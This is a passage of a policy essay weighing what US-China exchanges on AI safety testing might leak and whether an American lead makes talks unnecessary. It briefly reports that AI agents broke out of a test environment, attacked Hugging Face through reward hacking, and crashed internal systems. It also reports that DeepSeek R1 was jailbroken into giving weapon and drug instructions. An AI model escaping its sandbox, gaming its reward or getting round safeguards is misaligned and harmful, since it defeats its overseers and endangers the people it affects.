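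The suspicion behind the Cox Report persists. Hecker compares that report with *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report that accuses the Energy Department of letting Chinese institutions exploit American research. He considers the alarm counterproductive, but he also wants the United States to protect the technologies in which it still leads.

### Where the comparison with software fails

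RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of permissive action links to AI. The United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a rival safer, and experts who already know each other will find it easier to cooperate later. The failed restart of the laboratory exchanges supports the second point. Hu and Hecker knew each other and agreed on much of what they wanted to do, but could not overcome the mistrust between their governments.

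The comparison is weaker when it comes to copying. A Soviet engineer who read McNaughton's speech still had to design a lock, manufacture it and fit it to a warhead without making the warhead unreliable. An AI developer who reads a clear description of a training method may be able to write the code in a few days and run it on chips the company already owns. If the American side also hands over the code, the developer doesn't even have to write it. The 1962 disclosure was fairly safe because sharing a principle was very different from sharing a design, but the difference is much smaller in software.

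A lock also doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although a government might feel able to deploy locked weapons more widely. But a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful to a company or an army. Some kinds of AI safety research can resemble the Chinese warhead tests of the 1990s more than the locks. RAND therefore warns against advancing China's AI capabilities by helping to make its systems safer, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead.

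Software can be hard to copy. A method may work only with large amounts of computing power, or depend on skills that its inventors never wrote down. Ding's finding about complex technology would then apply to AI as well. A short description of the method would reveal little, but it would also do little to make the other country's systems safer. Engineers who worked together closely enough to improve those systems would have to reveal more about their own systems.

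## Sharing AI safety research with Chinese counterparts

The United States may soon have to decide which AI safety methods to share with China. On 10 November 2026, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the best available test of the claim that talks leak technology, because it would involve technical knowledge, while the rest of the dialogue consists mostly of warnings and principles.

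Race-to-win advocates have seldom explained how such a leak would happen. McGuire suspects Beijing of using safety talks to obtain technology, but seems to be thinking mainly of chips. The most detailed account comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, who would like cooperation to work. Their 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describes how joint safety research could harm a participating country and assesses four kinds of research for those dangers.

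### What an exchange could contain

Bessent did not say which practices he meant. A pre-release test usually begins with a particular danger, such as a model that could help someone grow a pathogen. Testers write tasks that measure the danger, try to draw out the model's best performance, grade the answers and compare the score with a limit that the developer or a government has chosen. A high score may lead the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. The two governments could share any part of this process, at very different levels of detail:

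- Published methods and software, such as Inspect, the testing framework of Britain's AI Security Institute, or Singapore's Project Moonshot.
- Procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task and who can hold up a launch.
- Unpublished test designs, including the skills that the tasks cover and the instructions that graders follow.
- Results for a named model, including the points at which its safeguards failed.
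- Private test questions, and the prompting techniques that produce the highest scores.
- Joint tests, in which each government's specialists work on the other country's models. American and British institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but as allies.

"Best practices" most naturally means procedures. Bucknall and colleagues count joint tests as collaboration, but they would probably call an exchange of procedures coordination, because each government would still test its own models separately. But officials can read published material at home, so a delegation that wants useful meetings will be tempted to bring something from further down the list.

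### How safety research can help a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that also makes models more useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict what people prefer, and developers then train the main model to score well on the predictions. Safety researchers wanted a way to make AI systems follow intentions that nobody could write down as a formula, but the method also turned programs that only continued a text into assistants that customers would pay for. People can use criteria other than safety when they compare answers, so a company can also use the method to make a model more persuasive. The method has been public for years, so researchers could not leak it at a meeting now. The worry is that they could leak the next such method, which may look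 harmless until somebody finds a commercial or military use for it.

Tests of dangerous capabilities carry a different risk, because a rival can use them to develop those capabilities. A developer who wants a model that can attack computer networks can use a good test to check whether each change has helped. If a computer can grade the test, the developer can also train the model on the score. Testers also look for techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and those techniques work just as well for someone who wants to use the dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks and is now a standing instruction in some reasoning models.

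Test results can also reveal where a model is weak. The China Media Project, a research group, got DeepSeek's R1 model to give accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. The group's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that this took five minutes, whereas British government testers took up to seven hours to break some models. A report that described a working attack would save its recipient the time needed to find one. Such a report could also show how capable an unreleased model is, which any competitor would like to know.

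Finally, meetings create personal contacts that help with recruitment and spying. A Chinese official who attends several rounds will learn which American engineers understand a subject and what they avoid discussing, and someone may later offer one of them a job or a bribe. The physicist Peter Lee gave away laser secrets through such contacts. People who work together for years pass on much more than they would in meetings. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models.

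The likely Chinese counterparts make these concerns more serious. Zhou Bowen chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, a national standards committee, and runs Shanghai AI Lab, which builds its own models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* calls the working group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its vice-chairs include people from the national cyber emergency team and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Anything the group learned about testing could therefore reach both a model developer and a security ministry. An American delegation would probably include security officials too, and the Chinese side may have the same worry.

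### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers of cooperating with a rival on safety research:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival more than the country that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

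They apply these to four areas. Verification covers ways to check claims about a model or a data centre. Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, including a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing power, and evaluations are tests of AI models.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm | Judgement |
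|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable, if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Possible, especially through inspections or work on chips | A hidden backdoor could let a cheat appear to comply | Less challenging |
| Protocols | No, on established topics | Minimal, where both sides share the knowledge | Little, if they avoid sensitive topics | Not directly, but governments can bend standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
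| Infrastructure | Possible, though probably only slightly | Possible, but harder to hide on a shared system | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except by giving developers a target | Yes, through prompting techniques and measures of progress | Depends on the subject: likely for cyber attacks, unlikely for bias | Limited for shared question sets, greater with access to models | More challenging |

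Bessent's plan falls between two of these areas. An agreement on when to test and who sees the results would be a protocol, but if the two delegations compare the tests themselves, they are cooperating on evaluations, where the researchers are more cautious. The researchers add that governments need not avoid the harder areas, and that tests of less sensitive matters, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, are much less dangerous.

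The paper assesses only the risks of each area and deliberately leaves the benefits to others. That is a serious gap for anyone using it to plan a dialogue, because a subject can be safe to discuss but not worth discussing. Its judgements rest on argument and a few historical examples, because nobody has measured what leaks from a joint project. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might have worried more about inspections than about prompting techniques.

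Verification looks like the best research to share once benefits are considered too, because the lack of it is the main obstacle to any binding agreement on AI. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Sharing protocols may be riskier than it seems. The researchers describe how Chinese companies and officials pushed telecommunications standards through an international body, then used trade rules to impose them on foreign companies in China. They consider this an exception, but it shows that a country can lose commercially from a standard without giving away a secret.

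### Three items put to the same questions

An American delegation preparing for a meeting on testing practices might consider sharing three items. The first is a published interpretability method, a way of working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. The second is a private set of questions that measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The third is a two-page summary of an incident in which an AI agent broke out of a test environment.

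| Question | Interpretability method | Biology questions | Incident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What capability would China gain? | Little that it could not get from the paper | A target to train towards, and hints about which steps are hardest | Little, unless the summary explains the attack |
| What secrets would come out? | None in the text, some if the inventors answer questions | The questions, and part of what American experts know about making pathogens | Possibly a security flaw, or the abilities of an unreleased model |
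| Is it already public? | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| What would the United States gain? | Safer Chinese models, if developers there use the method | Very little, and the test would lose its value | A similar summary in return, if Beijing reciprocates |

A delegation to China can share an interpretability paper, since Chinese researchers already publish in this field, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. Whether to bring the researchers who invented the method is a harder decision, because they know which approaches failed and which settings matter, and little of that is published.

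The Americans should keep the biology questions private. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its real abilities, so sharing them would damage the test. The Americans could still describe what the test covers, how human experts performed on it and how graders marked the answers. It may also be possible to run the questions on a Chinese model without revealing them. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. But this would require letting a foreign government's test run on an unreleased model, and Chinese officials might be reluctant to let Americans see the score.

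The incident summary is much safer to share after the flaw is fixed, but by then it no longer works as a warning. A sensible compromise is for the Americans to send the urgent warning through the incident channel without technical detail, and to bring the full account to a later meeting.

Chinese developers could use such an account because their agents have the same underlying problem. OpenAI found that a main cause of the Hugging Face attack was reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to raise its score. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* quotes researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team who in June 2026 called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

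### Distillation, chips, publication and theft

Judging what an exchange would leak requires knowing what China already obtains. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens through distillation, the largest figure from any official source. At about three-quarters of a word per token, one billion tokens would fill some 15,000 hundred-page testing manuals. Volume is a poor measure of value, since one page about an unpublished technique could matter more than a million ordinary answers. But distillation copies the abilities that make a frontier model valuable, and a testing manual contains none of them.

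The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Chinese officials and commentators have begun to argue that banning it is an unfair trade practice and a sign of American technological hegemony, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian reports that several people in Washington told her they wanted stricter measures against distillation. They hoped for a wider American lead, which would make it easier to slow down. She doesn't report any of them saying that safety exchanges help China catch up.

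Chinese AI developers are shorter of chips than of ideas. In March 2026 Reuters reported, in an article listed by the Hoover Institution, that Chinese universities with military links had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted AI chips. Other Chinese companies rented so many chips abroad that the US government wrote a new rule in response. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is adapting to its shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen models, also cited chip constraints in January when he put the chance of China overtaking the United States within three to five years at 20 percent, according to *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026). Advice on how to test a model does not relieve this shortage. It could help a company waste less of its computing power, but only if it improved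 training as well as testing.

Researchers already publish most of what a cautious exchange would share. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though Bucknall and colleagues note that most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Chinese researchers who presented their work to the American podcaster Nathan Labenz credited METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as inspirations. He also learned that a big Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to monitor the American safety debate and report on it daily (The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*).

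Specialists from both countries also meet regularly. On 18 and 19 May 2026, within days of Trump's visit to Beijing, Singapore hosted an international scientific exchange on AI safety. The steering committee for the resulting report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), included Zhou Bowen, the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. They took part as individuals. At an official meeting on general safety methods, at least one senior Chinese official would therefore already know the material, because he helped to write it.

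Chinese and American scientists could start meeting less often. According to a March 2026 South China Morning Post headline listed by the Hoover Institution, China urged a boycott of a top American AI conference over a sanctions ban. If scientists do meet less, official exchanges will account for more of the information that passes between the two countries, both useful and dangerous.

Theft is the hardest channel to compare because a successful theft may never be discovered, so any official count would be too low. It could also be the most damaging. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and someone who copies them has the whole model, including abilities its developer has not tested. Losing even a complete set of private test questions would do little harm by comparison. This is a reason to guard the weights, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together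 on general standards for securing them, as countries have done for encryption, provided each keeps its own defences secret.

### What comes back from China

The leakage claim assumes that knowledge flows mainly from the United States to China. That is still broadly true in safety research, but Chinese output has grown quickly. The usual source for figures is Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tracks and promotes AI safety work. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous half-year and named 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report found around 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab contributed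 to about one paper in ten.

Concordia's count of frontier safety papers almost quadrupled in two years, but it includes weak papers as well as strong ones, and it compares an average for 2024 with later figures for single months. Concordia also decides what counts as frontier safety and has an interest in showing that the field is healthy. ChinaTalk's article is more pessimistic, describing a field with almost no independent funding, where state institutions lead and graduates who care about AI risk are expected to find other work.

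Some Chinese AI safety research would be useful to Americans. One issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists papers on making protein-design models safer and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. Another describes a state-affiliated think tank's tests of coding models, which found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Concordia also runs a public monitor of frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*).

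Chinese models are also useful to American researchers. Researchers need a model that lies to test whether a technique can detect lying, and until recently they had to build one. In January 2026 a team of scientists from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used Qwen3 and Kimi K2 instead. Both models withhold what they know about politically censored subjects. The researchers already knew the facts, so they could check whether their methods brought out the withheld information. Colville reports that the team considered Chinese models ideal for this work. The team needed no permission from Beijing because the models are free to download.

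The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure at all. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered all three of cyber attacks, biology and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, though the leading ones publish safety reports for some of their major launches.

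Information about incidents is just as hard to get. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and American federal law does not require full public disclosure either. Colville found that Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited open network connections and crashed internal systems, but none that broke into an outsider's computers. The developer Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese companies might disclose more in a private meeting between governments, or the authorities might forbid it. The Trivium podcast expects the authorities to forbid it after a major incident, and points to Beijing's handling of COVID-19.

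### Whether official exchanges would add much

Supporters of an exchange can make a strong case that it would add little to what China already learns. Chinese researchers read American safety work as it appears and meet the people who write it. To compete, Chinese companies need capabilities and computing power, which they obtain through distillation and through rented or smuggled chips. American officials would choose what to share and could limit it to procedures. On this view, critics who warn of leaks confuse safety research with the technology that decides the race.

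A sceptic can reply that the comparison leaves out the material an official exchange would be meant to share, such as private test questions, prompting techniques and a model's detailed results. These do not appear in journals, and distillation does not reliably reveal them, because a customer sees a model's answers but not how its developer tested it. There is little reason to hold an exchange that covers only public material, and a broader one would open a channel that China does not have. Existing leaks are also a weak reason to add another, particularly when Washington is trying to stop them.

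The reply is persuasive about private tests, which American officials should treat much as they treat security flaws. It is less persuasive about procedures, because some useful unpublished information would help a rival very little. An American tester could explain how long a proper biology test takes, how often first results are wrong and what went badly in an earlier release. This would help a Chinese company avoid mistakes in testing without bringing it closer to building a better model. The state-affiliated test of coding models also shows that an institution can report a general weakness without publishing the attack that exposed it.

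The Chinese side may have more to reveal. If SemiAnalysis is right, American officials know very little about how Chinese companies test the models they release, and could learn a good deal by asking. But some of those companies may not have tested for the worst dangers at all, in which case they would have no results to share. China's official priorities may differ too. The safety benchmark that the authorities began building in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and false statements, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It is also unclear who would speak for China. Its self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk. Zhou's working group is better placed to do so, and at its first meeting in March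 2026 he proposed that countries recognise each other's test results.

To recognise each other's safety tests, the American and Chinese governments would have to reveal details that a cautious exchange leaves out. Before accepting a Chinese result, an American agency would want to know which questions the testers asked, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous answers and whether the company had seen the test in advance. The Chinese side would ask the same about American tests. If the governments were unwilling to share these details, they would have to limit recognition to tests of minor risks.

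The best reason for Americans to help China test its models is that many people outside China use them. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. Once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, and a Chinese company that tests badly puts Americans at risk too. Sceptics would answer that a good test also helps the Chinese government identify which models are worth keeping for itself. Both effects are plausible, and which one matters more depends on what Beijing does with a model that fails.

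## Whether an American lead makes talks unnecessary

How much Americans need China to test its models depends on how soon those models become dangerous. Some race-to-win advocates argue that if the United States were far enough ahead, it could build its defences first and deal with Beijing later, or never. They assume a decisive lead, one so large and lasting that China could neither catch up nor resist American terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and Chris McGuire have each written a plan that depends on such a lead, but only Aschenbrenner's leaves out talks until the United States has almost won.

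### Three plans that rest on the lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner says he expects superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. He means AI much smarter than the best human scientists, whereas the Trump administration means AI in general. He wants an American-led alliance to keep a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that if it falls a few months behind, it may never catch up.

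Amodei's plan began as a coalition of democracies. In a 2024 essay, quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he proposed that the coalition use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and isolate its worst adversaries by offering the benefits of AI, the carrot, to a growing group of countries that supported it. In January 2026 he described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An essay he published that June still treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies behind export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

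Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during Trump's visit to China in May, argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and says the prospects for it are best when the American lead is large. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of his own plan, and in November he applauded the White House for setting up the incident hotline. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls it recommends, so its estimates of what those controls could achieve deserve some caution.

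McGuire also believes China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. He sees three ways to change that. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for goodwill, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or apply "maximum pressure" to widen the gap. He favors pressure, arguing that if Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap and considered American AI a profound threat, they would want an agreement that placed even modest constraints on the United States. They would also keep it, he thinks, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch them cheating.

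He would pair the pressure with a narrow dialogue on safety, which he thinks could build relationships and prepare for real negotiations. So neither McGuire nor Amodei treats the lead as a reason to refuse talks, and Aschenbrenner's plan also ends in a negotiation. Someone who opposes all talks needs a stronger premise than any of the three defends.

### How far ahead the United States is

McGuire's estimate of eight months dates from May 2026. Anthropic said "at least several months" in the same week and stressed the uncertainty. Two later estimates are slightly lower. ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months in December. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reported that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, putting the lead at six to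 nine months.

Two narrower measures give shorter gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has put open models about four months behind the frontier, and Britain's AI Security Institute has found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, so it is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States only while Chinese companies release their best models openly. Anthropic says they are starting to keep those models to themselves.

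The figures also depend on which American model the gap is measured from. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected partners use its Mythos model. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match it, so the gap measured from Mythos was already longer than the average. American companies may be further ahead with the models they hold back than with the ones they sell, because other developers can't easily learn from a model they can't use.

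The American advantage in compute is much larger. McGuire says that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire's figure for 2026 is probably lower because it covers all American firms, including Google and Amazon, which also design chips. Both comparisons count only new Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American ones, and 80,000 Hours puts the total American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1, which would give China about 6 percent of the American total.

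China is only half a year behind the United States with a sixteenth of the compute, which may seem odd. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, a 16-fold advantage should be worth 14 to 29 months.

ChinaTalk attributes most of the difference to "drafting", a cycling term for riding behind someone to face less wind. Chinese companies distil American models, but they also copy methods that American companies have already proved, read their publications and train on similar data at lower cost. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. That is within Anthropic's range but below the 18 to 24 months that McGuire thinks much tighter controls could produce.

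Nobody has settled how large a lead the United States needs. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that they meant "the larger, the better". Someone who holds that view will never think the lead is large enough to start talks.

### What eight, eighteen or twenty-four months would buy

Taken at face value, McGuire's four-month doubling time for AI capability gives a simple formula:

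gap in capability = 2^(lead in months ÷ 4)

At one doubling every four months, an eight-month lead makes the leader's best model 4 times as capable, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. Suppose capability means the length of job that a model can finish alone, and the best Chinese model can finish a half-day job. The best American model could then finish a two-day job with an eight-month lead and a 32-day job with a 24-month lead.

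Many dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with the best model elsewhere, so even a gap that large would not remove them. A model might become dangerous once it can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The pathogen would be just as deadly if the United States had a model 64 times more capable. If an American model crosses that threshold in January 2028 and both countries progress at the same speed, a Chinese model crosses it after a delay equal to the American lead.

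| American lead | Gap in capability | Chinese model crosses the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | About 3 times | Mid-July 2028 |
| 8 months | 4 times | September 2028 |
| 18 months | About 23 times | July 2029 |
| 24 months | 64 times | January 2030 |

The two countries may progress at different speeds. Suppose tighter controls lengthen China's doubling time from four months to six, while the American one stays at four. China starts two doublings behind, so it needs 12 months to reach today's American level. In a year, the United States will be three doublings higher. China will need 30 months from today to reach that level, so the lead will be 18 months. For the level the United States reaches in two years, the lead will be 24 months. McGuire gives no calculation for his range, but a slowdown of this size would produce it. Chinese models would still eventually cross every threshold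 unless their progress stopped.

The lead therefore buys delay. That would be enough to make talks unnecessary only if all of the following were true:

- The lead is decisive, and it lasts.
- The danger comes only from China, not from American systems.
- American defences are ready before Chinese models cross the threshold.
- China neither attacks the leader nor cuts corners to catch up.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

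Aschenbrenner supports his claim about military dominance with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

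The comparison depends on that acceleration. If military technology keeps advancing at its present pace, an eight-month lead amounts to eight months of ordinary progress, and armies usually take longer than that to buy new equipment and learn to use it. Anthropic expects governments to field new targeting or hacking abilities within weeks. Software might spread that fast. The drones, interceptors and factories in Aschenbrenner's scenario would take longer to build, although he expects robots to speed that up too.

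Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome China's arsenal by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sending in swarms of tiny drones and building huge numbers of missile defences. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt this. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off any network that hackers could reach. Small drones sent to jam every missile launcher would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. No president could count on 95 percent success in such an attack. Aschenbrenner could answer that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. That is true, but it is a poor basis for deciding in 2026 that diplomacy is unnecessary.

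A decisive lead would also have to last, and Aschenbrenner doubts that the present one will. He wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could easily steal their key methods, some of which a spy could explain in a one-hour call. Stealing a finished model's weights would immediately erase the lead in that model. Aschenbrenner also expected China to build power stations faster than the United States. Judging by the 2026 compute figures, he seems to have underrated the shortage of chips, but better chip controls would not prevent the theft of methods or weights.

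China might not need the best models either. Alexander describes its strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models but putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and drones. Anthropic also warns that rapid adoption in China could make up for less capable models. It wants the United States to have a large lead, but expects a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. If this is right, the moment Aschenbrenner envisions for offering terms may never arrive. Stefan Bauschard makes a similar objection to Amodei in *The Race to What?* (2026), asking which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long.

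### Accidents in American laboratories

A lead does not protect the United States from its own AI systems, and the leading country encounters each new danger first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on American models, so a 24-month lead over China would not have prevented the attack. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

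Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that an arms race makes sense only if someone can win it. Being first is no advantage if the winner loses control of its AI, and Brakel pointed out that Aschenbrenner himself calls control of AI much smarter than humans "an unsolved technical problem".

Race-to-win advocates reply, with good reason, that the leader can slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner calls this cashing in part of the lead. He imagines American companies delaying by six months at a critical moment to make sure their systems are safe, or devoting much of their compute to safety. He thinks they would not dare do either if China were only two months behind.

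The present lead, however, is too short to allow much delay. A six-month delay would cut an eight-month lead to two months, which Aschenbrenner says leaves no margin. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he also says that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting China pull ahead. A year is longer than every current estimate of the lead, and two years would use up the largest lead that McGuire thinks possible.

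ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead by less than this subtraction implies, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But the American companies would still be building and testing more capable models during the delay. A later release date would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Limits on compute, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects these limits to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

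Ordinary safety rules would reduce the American lead much less. Alexander estimates that the testing and disclosure laws under discussion in 2025, together with the likely next round, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. By his figures, that would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold, a loss of three to six days of lead. He contrasts this with a proposal to sell China advanced chips, which could have cut the advantage to about twofold, a lead of only four to seven months. An agreement with Beijing to test models before release would therefore reduce the American lead very little, provided it did not include chip sales.

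China cannot prevent an AI accident in California, and American law can do more about one than any summit. But if talks led China to slow down too, American companies could take longer over safety than their lead alone would allow.

### Whether defences would be ready

Bessent gave the simplest defence of relying on the American lead in a November 2026 interview, where he also announced the understanding with Xi on military AI. He said American laboratories with a "substantial lead" are "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*. The idea is that defenders get each new capability first and can use it to repair weaknesses before an attacker has anything comparable.

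There is some evidence from software that this works. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Firefox has a single developer that can send a repair to all its users. A hospital that depends on old equipment from a dozen suppliers will take longer to secure, and some of the equipment may never be repaired.

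Suppose hospitals need 12 months to protect themselves after an American model first becomes able to break into their systems. An eight-month lead would leave them exposed to a Chinese model for four months, while an 18-month lead would give them enough time. If preparing vaccines and protective equipment against engineered pathogens takes three years, even a 24-month lead leaves a year of danger. These times are invented, but a longer lead is valuable in both cases, and how long a lead is enough depends on the threat, because defences against hacking may be ready long before defences against disease.

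Anyone can download the models that Chinese companies release openly, and some have weak safeguards to begin with, so an attack could come from someone other than the Chinese government. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This result covers one DeepSeek model from 2025 and one technique. Later Chinese models may do better, though Anthropic says an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 found a similar pattern.

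A lead delays the day when such a model release becomes catastrophic, but it gives Washington no say in whether the release happens. Beijing could forbid the release, and American officials could ask it to do so in talks. China has its own reason to agree, since the same model could help someone attack China.

### How a trailing China might react

A larger and more threatening American lead gives China stronger reasons to stop the United States from using it. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike in the early period of superintelligence, and a strong temptation to disable a rival's data centres before the rival gains an irreversible advantage. He would offer China a deal partly to avoid a last attempt at sabotage. He also notes that his date for human-level AI, about 2027, roughly coincides with the date by which some analysts expect China to be ready to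 invade Taiwan, where Nvidia has most of its chips made.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, explains why rivals might act against the leading country whatever its intentions. A country that builds superintelligence could use it to threaten everyone else or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, probably starting with cyberattacks. Brakel goes further and expects China and Russia to take pre-emptive military action against a country about to gain a decisive advantage, with a risk of nuclear war.

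China did nothing close to this up to 2026. It answered American chip controls with export controls of its own and kept meeting American officials. That is reassuring about the present level of pressure, but China was then only six to eight months behind and believed it could catch up. Its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it were two years behind and thought the gap was permanent.

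China's beliefs about AI matter as much as the size of the gap. In 2025 Alexander thought that the Chinese, with a few exceptions, did not really believe in superintelligence, and that this explained why they seemed relaxed about being a year or two behind. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to start a war over it, but it also has little reason to make concessions to a country that is ahead in AI. McGuire's plan depends on China fearing the American lead. His "maximum pressure" has to frighten Beijing enough to negotiate but not enough to attack, and he does not explain how Washington would know how much pressure is too much.

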